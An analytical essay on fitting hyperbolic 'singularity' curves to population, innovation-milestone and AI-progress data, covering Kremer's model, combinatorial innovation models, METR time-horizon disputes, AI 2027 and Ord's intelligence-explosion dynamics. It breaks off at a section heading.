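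## Checking whether a mechanism supports the curve

World population followed a hyperbola closely until the 1970s, when growth began to slow. Nobody could have predicted the slowdown from how well the curve fit, because a fitted curve only describes past data. To justify extending the curve, a forecaster has to know what has been driving the growth and whether it will continue to do so.

Ordinary feedback, in which every person has the same number of children or every invention leads to the same number of further inventions, produces only exponential growth. A mechanism for hyperbolic growth has to explain why a population ten times larger adds a hundred times as many people a year.

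### More people, more ideas

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) derives such a feedback loop from two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population rises until the available technology can feed no more people. The second is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so twice as many people have twice as many ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea, so each invention helps everyone.

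Let p be the population and A the level of technology. On a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = A·p^α

where α is between 0 and 1, because each additional worker on the same land adds less. Income per person is then A·p^(α-1). If population growth always pushes income back to the same subsistence level, p must be proportional to A^(1/(1-α)). With α at 2/3, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

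The growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of potential inventors:

(dA/dt)/A = g·p

where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1-α) times as fast as technology, so

dp/dt = [g/(1-α)]·p²

which is the rule for hyperbolic growth.

Korotayev, Markov and Grinin, in *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History*, explain the square with an example. If population has grown from 10 million to 100 million, technology must have become about ten times better at feeding people. There are also ten times as many people to improve it. The yearly improvement in technology is therefore 10 × 10 = 100 times as large, and so is the yearly increase in the number of people it can feed.

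Their compact model of the world economy adds S, the amount that an average person produces beyond subsistence. With N for population and a and b as constants, the two equations are

dN/dt = a·S·N

dS/dt = b·S·N

Since both right-hand sides contain S·N, the surplus per person rises in proportion to population, and dN/dt is proportional to N². The total surplus, S·N, is also proportional to N², so world output should rise as 1/(t* - t)², more steeply than population. This curve fits output estimates for the years 1 to 1973 with an R² of 0.9986.

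If one feedback loop drives all the series, they should all have the same singularity date. Korotayev and colleagues get 2040 from the literacy rate, 2033 from the number of literate people, 1990 from the share of people living in cities of over 250,000, and 2040 from the size of the largest city. Errors of a few decades are normal in such fits, so these dates neither refute a common cause nor give it much support.

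### Kremer's evidence

Kremer tested whether population growth is proportional to population size, using 37 periods from one million BCE to 1990. In his basic regression, each additional billion people raises the growth rate by 0.52 percentage points a year, and growth is practically zero when the population is near zero, as the model requires. The regression has an R² of 0.92. Its slope corresponds to a hyperbola with a constant of 191 billion, which is between the 179 billion in the 1960 population equation and the 215 billion in its rounded version.

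The high R² comes mostly from recent centuries, because ancient growth rates were so small that missing them by a large factor barely lowers R². In Kremer's data, population doubled from 7 to 14 million between 4000 and 3000 BCE, which is 0.07% a year. The slope gives 0.004%, nearly 20 times less. When Kremer gives longer periods more weight, R² falls to 0.62. He also finds signs of a break around 200 BCE and suggests that people settling new land may account for some of the faster early growth. If he leaves out the years after 1960, he can find another break in 1800, which fits Garfinkel's one-off transition rather well.

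In Kremer's favour, random errors in the ancient figures bias the data against his hypothesis. An estimate that is too low makes a population look smaller than it was and makes it seem to have then grown faster than it did.

Kremer's other test compares regions that were cut off from each other, so it does not need a long population series. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island. Larger regions would have started with more people, so they should have had more ideas and ended up with better technology and denser populations. The last column below gives the densities his model predicts when he chooses research productivity to match the Old World.

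| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

Around 1500, regions with more land had more advanced technology. The Old World ranked first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunters and gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and fire-making. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order only one time in 24.

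Kremer's best evidence that larger populations produce faster technological progress is a comparison of regions. But there are only four regions, and they also differed in other ways, such as climate and which plants and animals people could domesticate.

The comparison is much weaker evidence for the square. To match the Old World, Kremer needs research productivity about six times higher than in his regression, and the model still gives the Americas only a sixth of their actual density. With productivity that high, the Old World's population would have become infinite in about 1570. Kremer suggests that the population in 10,000 BCE may have been larger than the estimate he used, and that he should perhaps have treated sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. With both changes, the model gives the Americas about 0.2 people per km², which is much closer to the actual density.

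### How falling fertility breaks the loop

Kremer notes that his equation would make population infinite in finite time. But his full model removes the singularity by dropping the assumption that population adjusts instantly to technology.

People can have only so many children. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person starts to rise. In poor societies, higher income speeds up population growth, but above a certain income, further increases slow it down. Kremer cites several possible reasons, including longer education and higher wages, which make time spent raising children more costly. Technology continues to improve while population growth slows.

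World population never grew much faster than 2% a year. Kremer's regression line reaches 2% growth at 3.8 billion people. The world passed that population in the early 1970s, just as growth began to slow. Some agreement is expected, because he fitted the line to data that include those years. Still, the agreement shows how the loop that produced the acceleration could also have ended it, without famine or any outside limit.

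What happens to technology afterwards depends on whether new ideas become harder to find. Kremer considers a more general equation, which he takes from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g·p^ψ·A^φ

Technology can keep growing at a constant rate with a constant population if φ is 1, but needs a growing population to do so if φ is below 1. Kremer combines the hyperbolic past with modern growth of 2% a year in technology and 1% a year in the population that does the research, and gets φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2. With those values, the growth rate of technology would fall towards zero if population stopped growing. The same mechanism can therefore produce hyperbolic growth in the past and no acceleration in the future.

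### Combining old things into new ones

More than half of the milestones on the Modis list predate modern humans, so a loop of people and ideas can't explain them. Korotayev and colleagues suggest a similar loop for marine life, in which more diverse species form more complex communities, which then allow more diversity. But that loop would have its own constants, and there is no reason to expect it to give the same date as human population growth.

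Bellina and colleagues propose a mechanism that could cover the whole list. They build on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", the set of things that are one step away from what already exists. New things arise by combining old ones. If there are M things, the number of ways to choose i of them is the binomial coefficient "M choose i". Larger combinations are harder to realise, so the model lets only a fraction α^i of them succeed, with α between 0 and 1. Adding up the successful combinations of every size gives (1+α)^M - 1, and for large M the 1 hardly matters:

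dM/dt = ν·(1+α)^M = ν·e^(βM), with β = ln(1+α)

Here ν sets the time scale. The milestone rate, which they call ρ, is dM/dt. Each new milestone multiplies ρ by 1+α, so ρ has a proportional growth rate of β·ρ, and

dρ/dt = β·ρ²

The solution is a hyperbola with a constant C of 1/β.

Bellina and colleagues fit α at 0.670 for the Modis list and 0.837 for Panov's. The corresponding values of C are 1.95 and 1.64, almost the same as the 1.97 and 1.67 from fitting a hyperbola without any mechanism. α is therefore C in another form, and the fit provides no new evidence that milestones come from combinations.

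They interpret α as the fraction of combinations that succeed, and think its similar values for the two lists suggest a similar underlying process. But α, like C, depends on how many milestones the compiler lists. Keeping only every second milestone on the Modis list would raise α to about 1.1, which is impossible if α is the fraction of combinations that succeed.

Some of the combinations are also hard to imagine, since the ingredients on the Modis list include the Milky Way and an asteroid collision. Bellina and colleagues say they know of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, so they assume that any combination could matter, but for population they allow only pairs. Choosing the allowed combinations separately for each series makes it easy to reproduce a known curve. Their model shows that combining old things can produce a hyperbola, but not that the milestone curve arose this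 way.

### Whether discrete steps remove the singularity

Bellina and colleagues warn that the singularity appears only when the model treats time as continuous. In the discrete version, each state follows from the previous one and remains finite after any number of steps. They argue that real systems are discrete too, so a singularity date does not indicate a coming slowdown or transition.

With fixed time steps, the rate never becomes infinite, but the results are hardly more plausible. If the fitted model for the Modis list advances in one-year steps, the rate climbs from about two milestones a year to 4, 12, 82, 3,500, 6 million and 20 trillion over the next six years.

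Their own forecasts move from one milestone to the next rather than in fixed steps, and put the two milestones after the Internet in 2045 and 2065. Since 2065 is later than their singularity date of about 2058, they conclude that the concept of a singularity does not apply to the discrete model. But each gap is the previous gap divided by 1 + β, or 1.513, which gives 45, 30, 20 and 13 years, and the sum of such gaps never exceeds 133 years. They start the 45-year gap in 1970, so the discrete model still has a singularity, at about 2103 instead of 2058.

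This stepping rule also fits the past badly. Starting from the first gap on the Modis list, which is 6 billion years, it gives a last gap of about 190,000 years, but the real one was 45 years.

The core of the warning is still sound. Inventing something and spreading it takes some minimum time, so the hyperbola must fail once the gaps between milestones get close to that minimum. The milestone dates contain no information about how long that minimum is.

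### Similar dates from different equations

Bellina and colleagues say it is a mistake to conclude, as some writers do, that one process drives both population and milestones because their hyperbolas are similar. Population itself follows a hyperbola, but for milestones only the rate at which they occur does. The researchers derive the population curve from interactions between pairs of people and the milestone curve from combinations of every size, so similar singularity dates are not evidence of a common process.

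They are right that similar dates alone don't prove the processes are linked, but the processes could be linked even though their equations differ. In Kremer's model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. If each milestone improves technology by the same percentage, the milestone rate is also proportional to population, and both curves have the same singularity date. This version predicts that the milestone rate fell below its hyperbola when population fell below its own.

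The pair model is less convincing than Kremer's as an explanation of population growth. The number of possible couples rises with the square of the population, but the number of actual couples does not. Bellina and colleagues regard the model as agreeing with recent data, although it gives an increase of about 120 million people a year, compared with an actual 75 million.

### Patents and ageing

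Patents are better evidence of how inventions combine technologies than a list of milestones, because patent offices label each invention with codes for the technologies it uses. Bellina and colleagues studied US patents from 1800 to 2020. The number of patents rose quickly until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since, with no sign of a singularity.

They explain this with the same combinatorial formula, using technology codes as the ingredients and patents as the products. The number of patents then grows exponentially with the number of codes. The number of codes rose roughly linearly until 1980, so patents grew exponentially over time. By 2020, about 160,000 codes were in use, and each new code came with about 820 new patents.

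The patent model has no singularity because patents do not become ingredients. A blow-up requires products to feed back strongly enough into the supply of ingredients. Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018), in *Technology networks*, find some feedback of this kind. They link two technological fields if patents in one precede patents in the other, within the same region, more often than expected by chance. The resulting network is compatible with a growing group of fields that benefit from one another. But exponential growth also involves feedback, so this does not settle which curve to expect.

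Inventions that become ingredients for later ones may still go out of use. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016) study how this affects the singularity in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*. The number of inventions N follows a hyperbola if each new invention requires two earlier ones and inventions don't age. They then add ageing by making older inventions less likely to be used, and measure an invention's age by how many others have appeared since.

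If usefulness declines slowly, as a power of age with exponent γ, the growth law is

dN/dt = constant × N^(k(1-γ))

where k is the number of earlier inventions that go into each new one. A singularity requires the power to be above 1, so k must be greater than 1/(1-γ). With γ at 0.25, combining pairs is enough for a blow-up. With γ at 0.5, pairs give exactly exponential growth and a blow-up needs more than two ingredients. With γ at 0.8, it needs more than five.

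If usefulness declines exponentially with age, no singularity occurs. The stock of usable inventions stops growing because old ones become obsolete as fast as new ones arrive, and N eventually grows linearly. Solé and colleagues call the growing mass of obsolete inventions a "black hole". Linear growth is slower than the exponential growth that Bellina and colleagues describe as the effect of ageing.

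The early part of the curve still looks hyperbolic. In one example, a hyperbola that matches the start has its singularity at time 250. At time 213, 85% of the way there, the oldest inventions are still more than 90% as likely to be used as the newest, so ageing has had almost no effect. Someone fitting the data at that point would get an excellent fit to a hyperbola and forecast a singularity that does not happen.

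The model leaves out limited resources, and Solé and colleagues did not design it to reproduce the patent data. Ageing may also matter less for the greatest milestones, since people still use farming and writing. But a forecaster who relies on old inventions being combined into new ones has to show that the old ones stay useful, and can't do so by fitting a curve well to past dates.

### AI that designs AI

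A loop that runs through machines instead of people would not depend on birth rates. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes that the growth rate of AI is proportional to the intelligence of the engineers who build it. Let A be the level of AI, I the level of human intelligence and k a constant. While humans are the engineers,

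dA/dt = k·I·A

and AI grows exponentially, because I is constant. When A reaches I, AI takes over the engineering, and A replaces I in the formula:

dA/dt = k·A²

From then on, growth is hyperbolic.

For example, Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance, which doubles every 18 months, and sets A to 1 in 2019. The fastest supercomputers were then about 100 times slower than the human brain, by a median estimate, so I is 100. AI would catch up after 10 years, and the singularity would follow 2.2 years later, around 2030. A tenfold error in I would move the date by only five years. Kendiukhov treats this date as a lower bound, partly because a computer as fast as a brain need not be as intelligent.

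The date depends much more on how strongly a better engineer speeds up progress. If growth after the handover follows dA/dt = k·A^n, a singularity requires n to be above 1. Growth also stays finite, as a double exponential, if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, so that a tenfold increase in intelligence adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it by ten.

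Kendiukhov considers the conditions for a singularity quite general, but the most important one is an assumption that past data cannot test. As long as humans of roughly constant intelligence do the engineering, the data reveal only the product k·I, not how progress would change with smarter engineers. Kendiukhov concedes that the present growth rate fits any value of I, and hopes growth will begin to depart from the exponential before the handover.

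Random shocks can also change the date greatly. In simulations that included them, growth exploded after about 26, 85 or 180 periods, compared with 25 without shocks. In some runs, it did not explode within 200 periods.

A singularity can occur in such a model without AI replacing its engineers. Kendiukhov also considers a pair of equations in which AI and economic output each grow at a rate proportional to the product of the two. These equations have the same form as those for population and surplus in the compact model of Korotayev and colleagues, and they also give a hyperbola. They would fail in the same way if more output stopped leading to faster progress in AI.

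None of this supports a hyperbola through all of history. In Kendiukhov's main model, growth is exponential until AI takes over the engineering, and the singularity date depends on k, I and n. Nobody can calculate these from the dates of the first mammals or the steam engine. A singularity caused by AI around 2030 would therefore agree with the milestone curve only by coincidence.

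## Fitting blow-up curves to measures of AI progress

If AI is going to cause a singularity, the acceleration should appear in measurements of AI systems long before it appears in lists of milestones. Since 2025, forecasters have been fitting blow-up curves to such measurements.

Measures of AI progress are better defined than milestone lists, because a test score doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what matters in history, and other people can repeat the test. But the series cover only a few years, and some have fewer than 20 data points. Also, once AI systems solve nearly everything on a test, the score levels off like a logistic curve even if the systems keep improving. A measure that extrapolates beyond the hardest task can have the opposite error and rise towards infinity.

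### METR's time horizon

The most disputed series comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR now has about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, that take people between one second and more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to its success rates:

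p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a doubling time on METR's updated tasks of 196 days for 2019–2025, but 131 days since 2023. A blow-up curve requires doubling times to shrink, but a single switch from a slow exponential to a faster one would also shorten them.

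### The LessWrong dispute

Soon after METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR*, proposed that the horizon H follows

H = C/(t* - t)^q

The author borrowed the form from condensed matter physics, where some quantities grow without limit near a phase transition. With q = 1, the form is ordinary hyperbolic growth. The fits gave singularity dates of 6 November 2025 for q = 1, 6 May 2026 for q = 2 and 15 November 2026 for q = 3. Even with q = 1, the mean squared error was a third of the exponential fit's.

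Another user, gjm, found the mistake in the code. The program had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the errors in hours. Errors in hours depend almost entirely on the newest models, because early horizons, such as GPT-2's of about a second, are practically zero. Fitting to logarithms gives every model equal weight, so the exponential had been fitted to all the models equally but scored mostly on the newest ones.

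gjm fitted both curves to the horizons in hours and got a total squared error of 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. A rerun gave 0.209 for the hyperbola. When both curves were fitted to the logarithms of the horizons, the hyperbola's error was about 6.9, compared with 1.29 for the exponential. The author agreed, corrected the post, and now says the idea has no experimental confirmation yet.

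For any fixed q, both curves have two constants, so neither is more flexible. But the author tried many values of q, which makes it a third constant in practice. The error kept falling until q reached 40, and the author ruled out such high values because exponents in physics are usually close to 1. The better fit at high q was already a reason to doubt the blow-up. The growth rate of the horizon on this curve is q/(t* - t), so matching the observed growth with q = 40 puts the singularity about two decades away. Over the few years of data, the growth rate then hardly changes, so the best-fitting blow-up curve was almost an exponential.

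### Forecasts for later models

The published dates and gjm's constants are enough to reconstruct each curve's predictions for models released after the dispute. All the curves pass close to GPT-5's horizon of 2.3 hours in August 2025. The last column gives METR's estimates.

| Model and release date | Exponential | q = 2 | q = 3 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 3.9 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.0 hours | 4.8 hours |
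| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 5.6 hours | 21 hours | 10 hours | 12.0 hours |

The curve with q = 1 is missing because its singularity came before either release. The curve with q = 2 rose too fast, and its singularity date has also passed without AI systems becoming able to do tasks of any length. The curve with q = 3 did best, which suggests that gjm's correction did not settle the matter. gjm's exponential, which doubles every 137 days, gave less than half of METR's estimate for Opus 4.6.

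But METR changed its tasks in January 2026, between the two estimates in the table. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon is 214 minutes instead of 137. Reducing the estimate for Opus 4.6 by the same factor gives a little under 8 hours, about midway between the exponential and the curve with q = 3. An exponential that doubles every three months would also fit both of the newer models. The correction of the LessWrong post still holds, but the newer data don't show that growth is merely exponential.

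*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the newer data up to GPT-5.2, tests several curves. It models each task's difficulty separately, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Four growth curves fitted about equally well but give very different forecasts. The table gives the mean date at which the horizon reaches each length.

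| Growth of the horizon | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The author also fitted a curve with a singularity to METR's data, using a Bayesian analysis that started with a range of plausible dates for the singularity. The data hardly changed that range, so they contained practically no information about the date, even though they cover the technology that is supposed to cause the singularity.

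### A logistic curve with the same mistake

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the horizon may soon level off. They fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models and found that growth had been fastest on 6 June 2025 and was already slowing. Their curve has a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

This comparison has the same flaw as the LessWrong post, but here it favours a ceiling instead of a singularity. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. They admit that the comparison isn't fair and say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

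Later models have also contradicted the curve. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling. GPT-5 had a horizon of 137 minutes two months after this curve's point of fastest growth, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours. METR's estimates are slightly higher than that for Opus 4.5 and far higher for Opus 4.6.

Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two logistic curves, one for the basic abilities of language models and one for "reasoning", in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. Growth in basic abilities was fastest in November 2024, and growth in reasoning was predicted to be fastest in June 2026. As one technology levels off, the next keeps the total rising, so a series of logistic curves can look like an exponential until the breakthroughs stop. This model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts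 until about July 2026, so measurements made before then couldn't distinguish between them.

### Why the newest points are the least certain

As in the milestone fits, most of the information about a singularity date comes from the latest measurements, which are also METR's least reliable. METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Every forecast for that model in the table above lies well inside that range.

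Part of the problem is a shortage of long tasks. None of METR's tasks takes people more than 30 hours, and a statistician who works with METR says that only about 5 of the 30 longest have times from people who completed them. The other times are estimates. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the leading models' time horizons by 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

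The estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on seemingly small choices:

- Leaving out the tasks that METR has published reduces it from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.
- Other reasonable curves for the success rates reduce it by up to about a third.
- Pretending that the model never fails a task under 15 minutes reduces it to 9 hours.

Counterintuitively, a better record can shorten the horizon, as in the last result, because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and make it cross 50% at a longer task. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made recent horizons up to 20% too long. Such a mistake makes growth look more explosive than it is because it lengthens the newest horizons most.

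METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If a model solved every task, the fitted horizon would have no upper limit. A blow-up in the series could therefore mean only that the tasks are too short.

### A horizon that becomes infinite

A different definition of the horizon does give a blow-up. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines a model's horizon as the task length up to which the model is more reliable than the people who attempted METR's tasks, rather than the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

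Suppose that the logarithm of the odds of success is a - b·ln t, with separate constants for the AI and for humans. Setting the two expressions equal gives the length at which they cross:

ln t = (a_AI - a_human)/(b_AI - b_human)

The constant b measures how fast reliability falls as tasks get longer. It used to be larger for AI systems than for people, but it has been coming down. When it reaches the human value, the denominator is zero and the horizon is infinite. This only requires the model to be more reliable than people at every length, not to have any infinite ability.

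On this measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's own measure over the same period. The post compares the curves using a version of the AIC, which penalises the hyperbola because it has three constants and the exponential has two. The resulting weights, which add up to 1, were 0.99 for the hyperbola and 0.01 for the exponential. For METR's 50% horizon, the hyperbola's weight was 0.45 and the exponential's was 0.55. The author left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and warns that the weights depend heavily on which AI models one includes.

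The hyperbola put the blow-up at 2 September 2026. Opus 4.5 nearly reached it in November 2025, with a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The best earlier model had a horizon of 440 minutes. The formula does have a blow-up, but its date depends on how hard the people in METR's tests tried. METR thinks they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If they could really complete 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the fitted 22%, the horizon of Opus 4.5 would fall from 800,000 years to 36 minutes.

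### Faster-than-exponential growth in AI 2027

AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes a very rapid takeover of AI research by AI systems. Its forecasts give some probability to ordinary exponential growth of the time horizon and some to faster growth. The authors' later AI Futures model controls this with a single number, d, which says how much harder or easier each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. If the difficulty translates directly into time and the first doubling takes T months, the next takes d·T, then d²·T, and so on. With d below 1, infinitely many doublings take

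T/(1 - d) months

The gaps between doublings shrink steadily, like the gaps between milestones in the milestone lists. The horizon follows the same curve as in the LessWrong post, with q = ln 2/ln(1/d), so q is about 8 when d is 0.92 and about 4 when d is 0.85.

The argument for a d below 1 is that a system as capable as a person should be able to handle tasks of any length, given enough time. Its horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. METR calls this a good argument for faster growth at some point in the future.

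Critics have mostly objected to how much depends on d. If the first doubling takes four months, all doublings are over after 50 months when d is 0.92 and after 100 months when d is 0.96, but they never end when d is 1. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* tried different values in the authors' model. Changing d from the default of 0.92 to 1 moved the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With a set of values chosen to reproduce the AI 2027 scenario, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moved the arrival from December 2027 to November 2034. METR notes that this parameter can shift the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it.

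A few more years of measurements may not be enough either. If the doubling time starts at four months, five doublings take 20 months when d is 1 and about 17 months when d is 0.92. That three-month difference is less than one doubling, while the error in a single horizon is often a factor of two, or one full doubling.

The claim of an infinite horizon is also open to doubt. People, too, become less reliable on METR's tasks as the tasks get longer. The human testers' 50% horizon was 98 minutes, and extending their curve gives a success rate of about 3% on month-long tasks. An AI could therefore beat people at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon. Defending the argument requires assuming that METR's testers are a poor guide to what people can do over months. That may well be true, but it leaves the forecast without a measured human level as its target.

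### Pedersen's five series

Pedersen's half-joking *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) avoids METR's data altogether. Pedersen fitted

y = k/(t* - t) + c

to five measures of AI progress. Each series has its own k and c, and all five share one t*. For any trial t*, finding the best k and c is a simple straight-line regression, so a program can search through the possible dates.

Pedersen first tried to minimise the total squared error, but the best t* was always at the far edge of the search range, however distant that edge was. This happened because a straight line fitted most of the data best, and a hyperbola with a very distant t* is nearly straight. He then fitted each series separately and kept only those for which R² peaked at a finite date. Only one of the five series passed, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, and its fitted singularity date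 was a Tuesday in 2034.

| Series | What limits its use |
|---|---|
| Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test | Can't exceed 100%, so a blow-up is impossible |
| Amount of text a dollar buys from a model | Depends on pricing, and newer models can cost more than older ones |
| Time between major model releases | Someone has to decide which releases are major |
| Papers on "emergent" behaviour | Counts researchers' interest and choice of words |
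| Share of code written by the assistant Copilot | Has two data points and can't exceed 100% |

The Copilot series has two constants of its own, so it fits perfectly whatever t* is and has no influence on the singularity date. The MMLU series has no influence either. A reader found three wrong scores in it, and correcting them left the date unchanged to the millisecond. Removing the paper count moves the date back to the edge of the search range.

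Pedersen openly acknowledges this and concludes that the acceleration is in human attention, not in the machines. The fit doesn't support even that conclusion, because a peak in R² shows only that a series curves upwards, and exponential growth does that too. If the number of papers doubled every year, the best-fitting hyperbola would still have a singularity roughly three years after the middle of the data. Pedersen left exponentials out because they never reach infinity, so any series that curved upwards was bound to produce a singularity date.

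The straight lines don't all rule out a blow-up. Pedersen scaled each series to run from 0 to 1 and inverted the gaps between releases so that shorter gaps score higher. If he subtracted the gaps from 1, a straight line means the gap shrinks by a fixed amount each year, so the rate of releases grows hyperbolically. In that case, the series he read as showing no singularity would be the one that most resembles the milestone lists.

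### A rival with a ceiling

Counts of AI systems can also support the opposite forecast. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, describe AI since 1950 as three waves, each following its own logistic curve:

L(t) = a0 + the sum of a_i/(1 + e^(-(t - m_i)/w_i))

For wave i, a_i is the height, m_i the midpoint and w_i the width in time. Their main data are the cumulative number of well-known AI systems up to 2023. The three fitted waves have midpoints of 1957, 1993 and 2024 and heights of 15, 63 and 1,665 systems. They conclude that the present wave is at its fastest now and, without a theoretical breakthrough, will fade in about 2035–2040, so a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

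Their three-wave model has an R² of 0.9996, compared with 0.945 for an exponential. They also fitted the log-periodic power law, a model of financial bubbles that ends at a critical time. It has an R² of 0.9995 and an AIC of 168.9, compared with 168.6 for the three waves. That difference in AIC is far too small to prefer either model, so a curve that levels off describes the history of AI as well as one designed to end in a crash.

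The height of the third wave is especially uncertain because its midpoint lies after the last data point. Jin and colleagues define the end of a wave as two standard deviations after its midpoint, when it has reached 97% of its height, so the end date depends on the fitted width. They checked the result on the number of AI papers and again got a midpoint around 2024 and a decline in 2035–2040. Those data also stop in 2023, so the check has the same main weakness as the original fit.

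The number of well-known systems is also a poor measure of progress. The curve would level off if companies released fewer systems each year, even if each one improved on the last by a larger margin.

### A step up instead of a blow-up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids most of these problems by scoring curves on how well they forecast later data instead of how well they fit earlier data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used four series: the logarithm of METR's time horizon, Epoch's own index of general capability, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola with a singularity, to the early part of each series and predicted the following six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the process.

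On the first three series, two straight lines gave the best forecasts overall, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI adds that several accelerating curves also did well on individual series, so the test doesn't exclude them. The three series that accelerated mostly measure programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models intensively. Progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

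This explanation resembles Garfinkel's one-off transition in economic history. A new method raised the rate of progress once, and a smooth accelerating curve fitted to both periods will make that step look like the start of a blow-up. Epoch's index now covers about two years after the step. Epoch estimated that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch puts the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, whereas on a hyperbola the rate would have kept rising.

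### How fast the feedback loop can run

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so the feedback loop that could cause a blow-up already exists in some form. But faster progress is not enough for a singularity. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the loop runs in steps and calls the length of one step the generation time. In each step, an AI has to design a better system, and someone has to train or build it before it can contribute.

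As with the gaps between milestones, a singularity is possible only if the generation time shrinks fast enough. Ord shows that the improvement per generation barely matters as long as the total grows without limit. If generation times shrink fast enough, adding only 1/n to capability in the nth generation still produces a singularity. Otherwise, even multiplying capability enormously in each generation doesn't produce one.

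An early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets the condition. In Ord's version, AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed, then run on the faster computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. In practice, new chips require factories to be built and new models require training runs, and the time these take cannot become arbitrarily short. Ord therefore considers faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity the normal outcome of such a loop.

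METR's doubling time is therefore the wrong measure for detecting a singularity. It can fall towards zero even if models arrive at regular intervals, because each model can multiply the horizon by more than the last did. The horizon would then grow faster than exponentially but remain finite at every date.

The need for more computing power also slows the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's horizon (plausible range 31% to 71%) and more computing power accounts for the rest. AI systems can speed up progress in algorithms directly by writing better ones, but growth in computing power depends on how fast companies can pay for chips, build data centres and connect them to electricity.

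## Interpreting a fitted date

A blow-up curve has no value at or after t*, so anyone who fits one still has to decide what will happen in that year. None of the main authors expects anything to become infinite, but they disagree about what will happen instead. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire summarise a 2020 book to which several of them contributed, and report an open debate about whether change will speed up further at the singularity, slow down, flatten out or collapse. If one curve is compatible with all four forecasts, the forecasters must be relying on something else to choose between them.

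### Kurzweil's event horizon and the year 2045

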